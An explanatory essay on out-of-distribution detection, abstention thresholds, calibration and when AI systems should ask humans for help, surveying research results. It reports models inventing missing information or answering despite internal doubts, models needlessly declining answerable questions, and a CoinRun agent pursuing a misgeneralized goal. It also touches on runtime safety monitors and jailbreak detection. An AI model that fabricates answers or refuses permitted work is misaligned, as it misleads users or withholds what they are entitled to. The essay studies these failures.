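# How an AI system should respond to inputs unlike its training data

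## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how can a system detect one?

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from a set of examples. In use, it often receives inputs unlike those examples, and it may then be wrong while reporting high confidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors. Even when working as trained, the robot could do a lot of harm in an office by using the harsh cleaning materials that worked well in the factory. It might also try to wash office pets with soap, because it had never encountered pets before.

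Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Amodei and colleagues describe it with two probability distributions, p₀ for the training data and p* for the inputs in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. Developers usually have many labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p*. Under those conditions, they want the system to often perform well on p* and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

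The second aim would matter less if developers could achieve the first. One standard method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between an input x and its correct answer y stays the same. Developers can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x) so that the training data resembles the data in use. The weights are unreliable unless the two distributions are close, and nobody can test the assumption without labelled data from p*. If the assumption is false, the system may fail without any visible sign. Such a failure can be harmful when the system takes actions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes an agent that overloads a power grid because it is confident, but wrong, that a region is short of power.

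*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses distribution shift mostly in terms of detection and robustness, but a short passage considers what a system should do after detecting an unfamiliar input. The natural response is to ask a human, but it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complicated, and asking may be impossible when time is short. For urgent cases, the paper cites existing methods for choosing conservative policies, but it reports no known work that combines them with a detector. An agent that can act could also gather information (moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room), experiment where little is at stake (trying a dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting first), or seek out practice (listening to accented speech). The paper calls the problem of how to respond "mostly unexplored" for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by acting and receiving rewards.

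### Confidence as an alarm

Every response on that list needs a trigger. The simplest is the confidence that a classifier already outputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well this works.

A neural network that sorts images into classes first computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If a network has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the cat logit rises from 2 to 4, the cat probability rises to 94%. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest change in the logits can produce near-certainty. The probabilities also sum to one whatever the picture, so even for a photograph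 of a bridge, the network divides all the probability among cat, dog and truck, with none left for "none of these".

The system treats an input as suspect if the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, falls below a threshold. This method doesn't require retraining the network or collecting examples of out-of-distribution inputs.

Where to put the threshold is a choice between missed detections and false alarms, so Hendrycks and Gimpel scored the detector with a measure that covers all thresholds at once. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here that means the chance that a random normal input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Some of their results:

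| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on the OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

In the random noise row, a digit classifier gave pure static an average confidence of 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. The AUROC was still 90% because real digits mostly received even higher confidence, and the detector needs only the ranking to be right. Agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy is a separate property, called calibration. In the last row, the ranking is also poor. The networks there labelled words with their parts of speech, and Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the low score to the weblogs being unusually close in style to newswire.

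These results come from small networks of a decade ago, and better detectors soon followed. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) kept the softmax but first divided the logits by a large constant. They also changed each image slightly in the direction that raised its top probability. This tended to raise the probability more for familiar images than for strange ones, which made the two groups easier to separate. Their comparison also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD images. On one pair of image sets, the older detector had an AUROC of 95.3%, but with its threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it let through 34.7% of the OOD ones. The new method cut that to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned its settings on 1,000 images from each OOD set, which few deployed systems could do,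 although they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

### What an alarm is worth

AUROC also doesn't account for how common OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves warned that it is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. For example, suppose that 1% of a system's inputs are OOD, and that its detector catches 80% of them but raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector would catch 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and raise 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only about 14% of its 575 alarms would be real.

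With these numbers, there are about six needless responses for each useful one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a useful response prevents more than six times the harm a needless one causes. Taking a second camera image would often meet that condition, but stopping a production line might not.

Whether 80% is a fair guess depends almost entirely on which unusual inputs the system receives. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on modern image classifiers, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of normal images. The normal images came from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one strong classifier, the best detector missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs from outside those classes. On a new and much harder set, the best detector for the same classifier missed 65.0%.

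The hard set consists of 655 ImageNet pictures that earlier annotators had mislabelled, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". All of them show something that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. Because these pictures had already misled human labellers, they are harder than typical inputs. Still, even the largest of the eight classifiers tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, missed 64.4% of them, compared with 80.2% for the oldest and smallest. At the largest model's miss rate, about one alarm in fifteen in the example above would be real, and nearly two thirds of the OOD inputs would raise no alarm.

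### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no refinement of the usual scores will close this gap. A classifier trained only to tell its own classes apart need not learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else, so its scores are only loosely related to whether an input comes from another distribution.

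Low confidence, measured as a low maximum probability, means that the classifier does not clearly favor one of its labels, which can happen with normal inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier should divide its probability among several labels. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with OOD images, the confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers can also have high confidence on OOD inputs. The scores did no better than chance at separating pictures of striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, from normal images. For a language classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold set to accept 95% of normal inputs also accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

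A second family of detectors ignores the labels and looks at features, the numbers a network computes just before the logits. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance. For each class c, developers record the average feature vector μ_c of the training examples, and they estimate a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around those averages. An input with features z then gets the score

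min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

which is its squared distance to the nearest class, with each direction scaled by how much normal data varies along it. A large distance counts as a sign of an OOD input.

Li and colleagues find two faults here. The first is that the features may not capture the difference between the training data and an OOD input. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the AUROC was 53.7%. The second is that even when the features do capture the difference, it usually lies along a few directions among hundreds, and the distance includes all the others as well. When the researchers used OOD examples to pick out the useful directions, the score improved by more than ten percentage points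 on average. But the directions that helped with one kind of OOD input hurt with another, so a developer who does not know which kind to expect cannot choose between them.

Developers can add a collection of strange inputs to the training data and teach the classifier to be unsure about them, a method called outlier exposure. This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted versions of familiar inputs, such as noisy images, which the system should ideally handle rather than flag. Developers can also add an explicit "other" class, which works when the strange inputs in use resemble the ones in training. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", later caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

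Combining many models, or otherwise estimating the uncertainty in a model's parameters, is also a flawed way to detect OOD inputs. This uncertainty shrinks as normal training data accumulates, and with unlimited data it would vanish, even though OOD inputs would still exist.

Larger models help, and Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining to anyone who must use these detectors. A larger model trained on more varied data learns more features, and some of them will separate OOD inputs from normal ones, but scale doesn't determine which features the detector uses. The gains are also slow on hard cases. For the largest model Li and colleagues tested, even a reference classifier trained on labelled normal and OOD examples fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best ordinary detector did worse than that classifier.

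Another approach is to drop the classifier and model the density of normal data, p(x), directly. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and the density supplies only the denominator. In a small example from Li and colleagues, normal data follow a bell curve centred at 0, OOD data follow one centred at 2, and the detector flags points that its fitted curve makes unlikely. The accurate fit, centred at 0, also flags normal points far to the left. A fit centred very far to the left models the normal data badly but is a better detector, because it treats points further to the right as more likely to be OOD, as the ratio does.

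The builders of these detectors do not seem to have rebutted the criticism directly, but there are partial replies. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, had already defended the ratio as a principled method. They agree with the critics more than they answer them, because the ratio needs some stand-in for the OOD data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives the practical defence that detectors added after training work with any model, do not affect its accuracy, and need neither retraining nor OOD examples.

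*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) provides the closest thing to an empirical defence. The researchers left large pretrained models unchanged and fitted two quite different detectors to the features of unlabelled normal data. One was a Mahalanobis distance without classes, and the other was a small generative model. As the pretrained models grew, both detectors improved and the gap between them nearly closed. With a large vision model, they reached an AUROC of 94.3% at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, a traditionally hard test because the two sets of small photographs have similar but distinct classes. These results suggest that weak features caused many of the earlier failures.

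Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that match images to written labels. The best model missed only 6.0% of the hard images when they supplied the true names of the strange objects as alternative labels, but 51.3% when they had a language model guess plausible near neighbours of each class instead. So the model's features were good enough, but it lacked a description of the outliers.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found the same pattern in 19 settings across documents, text and images. A simple classifier given labelled OOD examples separated them from normal data with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted on normal data alone matched it. The study also shows how a faulty test can give a misleading score. One detector had scored 32.6%, far worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data. The score rose to 91.1% after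 Balachandran removed the class and retrained.

Li and colleagues' strongest claim, that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have indistinguishable features, looks weaker for the largest models than for older ones. Their other claim holds up well, that a detector can't pick out the differences that matter unless it is designed with some idea of what the unusual inputs will be. The absence of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that an input is familiar, especially when the input resembles the training classes.

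### What the term means for a language model

Even for image classifiers, out-of-distribution detection is "notoriously ill-defined", according to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) in *ImageNet-OOD*. Some researchers want a detector to find objects from new classes, for which none of the system's possible answers is right. Others want it to find inputs on which the system will fail, including familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. These aims require different results when a system handles something new well or something familiar badly. An agent can also go wrong on inputs that neither kind of detector flags, if the goal it learned differs from the intended one.

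An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is harder to define for language models, because they are trained in stages and each stage has its own distribution. Pretraining uses a vast body of text, a second stage uses instructions paired with good responses, and a third often uses human preferences between responses. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore define an input as OOD for a particular stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. They define it as OOD for the model if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters to the task.

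A coding instruction in an unusual format can be out of distribution even if pretraining covered the code thoroughly, because instruction tuning may have contained nothing in that format. If the model then fails, it fails to follow the instruction, and giving it more facts about programming would not help. A question about yesterday's news, by contrast, has an ordinary format, but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

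The definition is clear but hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. Developers often publish little about their pretraining text, and some detectors cannot work without samples of it. One workaround compares how probable a text is under a base model and under its fine-tuned version. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), this takes a great deal of computation and assumes that the base model covers every anomaly. Alternatively, an operator can collect the prompts that a service normally receives and flag any that differ from them, which requires no knowledge of the model's original training data. The two detectors of Barkley and colleagues suit this use, and the slower one adds about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt to a model with four billion parameters. Such a detector finds prompts that are unusual for the service, which the model may still handle well.

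*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) treats OOD detection as vital to language-model safety, on the grounds that other safeguards are brittle under distribution shift. Some researchers now also treat detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) as an OOD problem.

Wang and colleagues also match the response to the kind of shift, and their list is longer than the one from 2016. They argue that a model should look up a recent fact it lacks and call a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication. For other inputs, it should break the problem into parts, check its answer and try again, abstain, or pass the matter to a human. Their position paper argues for this division of labour but does not test a system that carries it out. Such a system would have to tell a gap in knowledge from an unfamiliar format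 before it could choose a response. Wang and colleagues list that diagnosis as an open problem, which is even harder when the training data is only partly visible.

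## When should a system decline to answer?

For a system that only gives answers, the simplest response to a doubtful input is to abstain, which means withholding its best guess. Whether it should abstain depends on how likely the guess is to be right, and on how much harm a wrong answer and a missing answer would each do.

Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the system's answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, while abstaining costs c for certain. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, or

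p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error (c = 0.2), the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

Every scoring scheme for answers implies a confidence threshold for answering, even if its designer never chose one. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold is 50% under a common scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. If an error scores −2, the threshold rises to two thirds. On an exam that gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right is better than a blank. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning often rewards only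 success, as that exam does.

### Coverage and errors

In selective prediction, a system answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs the system answers. It also lowers the error rate among the answers given, if the score tends to rank right answers above wrong ones.

The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those questions are each hard to interpret without the other. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second gives far more correct answers. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

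Chow's penalties can be used to choose between the two models as they stand. With c = 0.2, the cautious model's average penalty is about 0.19 per question, nearly all of it from abstentions, and the bolder model's is 0.12. The cautious model is better only if the penalty for an abstention is less than about 0.11.

### Why shift undermines the rule

Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right, but the system has only the confidence it reports. The two match if the system is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a calibrated system answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, at most 20% of its answers will be wrong.

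Distribution shift can break this match. Suppose again that c = 0.2, and that on some shifted inputs a model reports a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 60% of the time. Since 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8, the model answers. Its reported confidence implies an expected cost of 0.1, half the cost of abstaining, but the actual expected cost is 0.4, twice the cost of abstaining.

A higher confidence threshold might help, but only if the model still scores its right answers higher than its wrong ones. If right and wrong answers all score 0.9, no threshold can separate them, and the best policy is to abstain on the whole group. Either way, detecting that the scores have become misleading usually takes labelled examples of the new data.

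Training after pretraining damages a language model's calibration more than its tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Earlier work had found that models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 models fine-tuned for chat on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the maximum softmax probability of the answer letter as the confidence score. The models were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But the scores still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC ranging from 52% for the least accurate model to 86% for the most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo.

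Plaut and colleagues then chose a threshold for each model using only 20 labelled questions. With a penalty of two points per error, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2. The experiment shows that a threshold can make up for calibration lost in training, though these models are now old. Because the 20 questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, the experiment does not test what happens when the questions change.

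Two studies from 2026 do test systems on data that differs from their training data. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained a classifier to separate simple sentences from complex ones in several languages. On familiar text, abstaining on the 10% least certain cases raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false ones, from 0.81 to 0.85. On text from other sources, the gains were smaller and unstable, and using some of the uncertainty scores to decide when to abstain made the results worse.

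Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to judge whether a 14-billion-parameter model's answers were right. They compared it with a calibrated filter based on the model's own judgement of its answers. On held-out questions from TriviaQA, the trivia collection used for training, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The filter let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. These figures combine results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. When the researchers applied the selector unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that abstains on everything. So for at least one threshold, its answers were right less often than the threshold required, as in the worked example.

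Thresholds can also fail without any shift if a model is consistently wrong. Semantic entropy, a popular confidence score, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that small models sometimes repeat the same false answer every time, so the score wrongly indicates high confidence. When they chose thresholds to meet strict error targets for one model on biomedical questions, the actual error rates were well above the targets. The results came closer when they added a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would be right.

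### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no correct definite answer, however much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Any particular dose is very unlikely to be right, so Chow's rule recommends abstaining unless the penalty for abstaining is nearly as large as the penalty for a wrong answer.

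AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions with false premises or missing details, and questions whose answers are unknown or have changed since the model was trained. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem, so a model does not have to refuse outright. Another language model classifies the responses, and its classifications matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

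Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well 20 models from the GPT-4o and o1 period abstain from answering. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on a medical set with missing details. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention, even on mathematics, by an average of 24% in the two models the researchers could compare before and after. The models often invented the missing information.

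The models' written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Better detection would not be enough in these cases, because the model already has the information and does not act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers cause this failure. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

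Some newer models have been tested. Pan and colleagues ran three leading models on parts of AbstentionBench in May 2026. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) covers multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. *SAGE-QA* (November 2026) uses SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some passages do not contain the answer.

| Unanswerable questions | Model | Share answered anyway |
|---|---|---|
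| Mathematics problems altered to have no solution | GPT-5.2 | 32% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 38% each |
| Questions with outdated answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 | 80% |
| Correct option removed, six benchmarks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17–54% |
| | Qwen models | 90–100% |
| Passage lacks the answer | Frontier models | 8.5–11.3% |
| | Open-weight models without extra tuning | 29–51% |

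The tests differ too much to show a trend, but the failure rate clearly depends on why a question is unanswerable. The frontier models usually detect when a passage they are given lacks the answer, but some seem much worse at detecting when their own knowledge is out of date.

Models have improved quickly on difficult factual questions that do have answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, whose score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's late-2026 revision, which drops questions most models had mastered.

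Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 with 68% correct, so it must get about 22% wrong and decline or only partly answer the remaining 10%. If those 10% count as abstentions and c = 0.2, its average penalty is about 0.24 per question, compared with 0.20 for declining every question. The comparison is a little unfair because the benchmark's scoring sets the threshold for answering at 50%. But it shows that even a highly accurate model may answer too often for a user who considers errors much worse than abstentions.

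### Training a model to abstain

Developers can filter a fixed model's answers with a threshold, or they can train the model itself to abstain. Arora and colleagues took the second approach, giving models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and an intermediate value for abstaining. When that value is 0.8, the break-even confidence is again 80%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained with this reward had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for a version that had no reward for abstaining, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower.

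The result is less impressive as a test of Chow's rule. The comparison version got 79.1% of the problems wrong, so it solved at most 20.9%. The cautious version therefore solved at most 17.8%, and at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right. Under its own reward, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every problem.

Standard reinforcement learning with the same rewards can go wrong in the other direction, and Arora and colleagues found that it sometimes produced a model that always abstains. Once a model almost never attempts an answer, it rarely experiences success, so training gives it almost no signal to start trying again. They avoided this by maximizing a different quantity, where a is the reward for abstaining:

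(1 − a) log P(success) + a log P(no error).

The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, so the method keeps pushing the model to solve problems. With two small models, it gave more correct answers and fewer errors than training a model to state its confidence and then applying a threshold to that confidence.

Does such training teach a model to recognize its mistakes, or just to make fewer of them? In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage. If r₀ is the error rate when the original model answers everything and k is the coverage, the error rate among answers is

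r₀/k − A − ((1 − k)/k) × D.

Here A is the gain from better answering, as a share of the questions answered, and D is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer. For example, suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If it withholds 20 answers and 84% of those are wrong, about 23 errors remain among 80 answers, a rate of 29%. A five-point gain from better answering would reduce that to 24%.

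One study compared TruthRL, a method that trains with the +1, 0 and −1 scheme, with thresholds applied to the original model. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced a wrong answer. A threshold on semantic entropy did just as well, at 84.6%, but a threshold on simple answer probabilities reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about five points.

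Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and filtered their answers afterwards. At the same coverage, the filtered models' error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though it was lower in only 17 of the 27 comparisons. The larger advantage of filtering is that an operator can change the threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Arora and colleagues partly avoid this limitation by training one model to follow instructions for five levels of caution.

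Training a model to judge its own abilities can also damage those abilities. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to predict whether they could solve a problem before attempting it. Fine-tuning on the labels alone left the models with an average of 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved their performance and usually gave better predictions, and some of this improvement carried over to unfamiliar datasets.

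For factual questions, the evidence favours making the model as accurate as possible and then filtering its answers with a good confidence score. A model trained to abstain should at least have to beat that combination when both answer the same share of questions.

### Should a monitor look for errors or for unfamiliar inputs?

A monitor checks a model's predictions while the model runs and discards those it classifies as unsafe. Many monitors are out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that OOD detection is the wrong target, and that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so even a perfect OOD detector would discard some correct predictions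 and keep some wrong ones.

One study simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on 27 OOD datasets, with two networks each. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. When the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, for example with changed brightness, the detector missed more errors and discarded many correct predictions.

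In one of their examples, a network that classified 93.7% of normal photographs correctly got 80.4% right after a moderate increase in brightness. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, answering all of the brighter pictures gives an average loss of 0.196, and abstaining gives 0.2, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures brings no benefit if the system abstains on the pictures it flags. After a stronger increase, accuracy fell to 55.2%, and abstaining on every picture would cut the average loss by more than half, although flagging the pictures as unfamiliar is equally correct in both cases. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to aircraft landing, repeats the conclusion that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for errors.

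Systems still have good reason to flag unfamiliar inputs. Any answer is wrong for an input from a new class, so every correct flag on such an input also catches an error. More importantly, confidence scores can fail under shift, as the worked example shows. A flag can then warn that a reported 0.9 no longer means a 90% chance of being correct. Developers can measure how well a monitor catches errors only where they have labelled data, and the most worrying conditions may be ones they did not foresee.

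These arguments are compatible if we treat the flag as evidence about p. Guérin and colleagues are right that wrong answers are what matter, and a flag justifies abstaining only if the model's accuracy on flagged inputs is probably below 1 − c. But detectors are unreliable under shift. In Khallaf and Sharoff's tests on new kinds of text, the scores based on distance from the training data were especially erratic.

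### The cost of declining too often

A system can avoid all errors by never answering. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. On an earlier version of its leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a model with about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful.

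A needless abstention withholds an answer to a question the model could have answered correctly, and it incurs the penalty c. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with abstention allowed. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average, when it should have raised it much more, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models.

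Some of these abstentions may have been justified, since a model that doesn't know the subject should abstain in both versions. But the models differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how much the missing answer affected their abstentions. A user who switched models could lose more than half of the answers without getting a system much better at detecting when no option is right.

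## When should a system ask a human, and what should it ask?

If a person is available, a system that is uncertain about its answer can ask for help instead of abstaining. A question takes up the person's time, and the reply may be wrong, so asking is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in errors outweighs the burden on the person.

Suppose an error costs 10, a question costs 1, and the human is right 95% of the time. Asking then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. If the system's own guess has probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), which is more than 1.5 when p is below 85%. More generally, if the human is right with probability h, a question costs q and an error costs E, the system should ask when

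p < h − q/E.

This is Chow's rule with the full burden of asking in place of the penalty for abstaining, and it fails in the same way when distribution shift makes the system overconfident.

Asking also becomes less useful as systems catch up with the people they ask. If a system is right 90% of the time and the human 92%, asking 100 questions prevents only two errors on average, so it is worthwhile only if those errors would do more harm than the 100 interruptions. But when the system is unsure what the user wants, the user usually knows best, however capable the system is.

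### A robot that asks when several actions remain plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a robot planner called KnowNo that decides when to ask without needing an accurate estimate of p. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

KnowNo has a language model write four candidate actions for a robot, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability of being right, and KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot presents them to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if none is right.

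The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The researchers collected 400 scenarios and labelled the right action in each. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so higher scores are worse. For a target of 85%, the basic version of the method uses the 341st lowest score (0.85 × 401, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2, and options with a probability of at least 20% stay in the set. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 90% and 5%, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot acts.

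If a new scenario comes from the same distribution as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of being among the lowest 341, in which case the set contains the right action. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a worse model keeps more options and asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 met the target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the researchers' main model.

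In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of trials, while the same planner without help completed 38%. KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. It asked at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a simpler method with the same planning accuracy. Across the experiments, it needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives. The user chooses a success rate and accepts however many questions it takes, because the method does not weigh the burden of a question against the harm of an error.

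The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

A more serious limitation is that new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Otherwise, the new score is not equally likely to take any rank, and the 85% guarantee no longer holds. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds how much the guarantee weakens in terms of the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With many calibration examples, the permitted error rate rises by about 2d − d². For a target of 85% and a distance of only 0.1, the guaranteed success rate falls to about 66%.

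That is a worst case, and actual results can be much better. *CoFineLLM* (2025) tested a similar planner on missions unlike its calibration data, and its sets still contained the right action at the target rate of 95%. In *C-GRPO* (2026), a language model calibrated on school mathematics also stayed well above the theoretical minimum on much harder science questions. But an operator who has not seen the new distribution cannot calculate d, so cannot know in advance whether the sets will contain the right answer often enough.

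### Asking after the mistake

An agent may also fail to ask because it learned the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in use. In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent that learns to run to the right-hand wall does as well as one that learns to look for the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent often jumps over it and keeps running to the wall.

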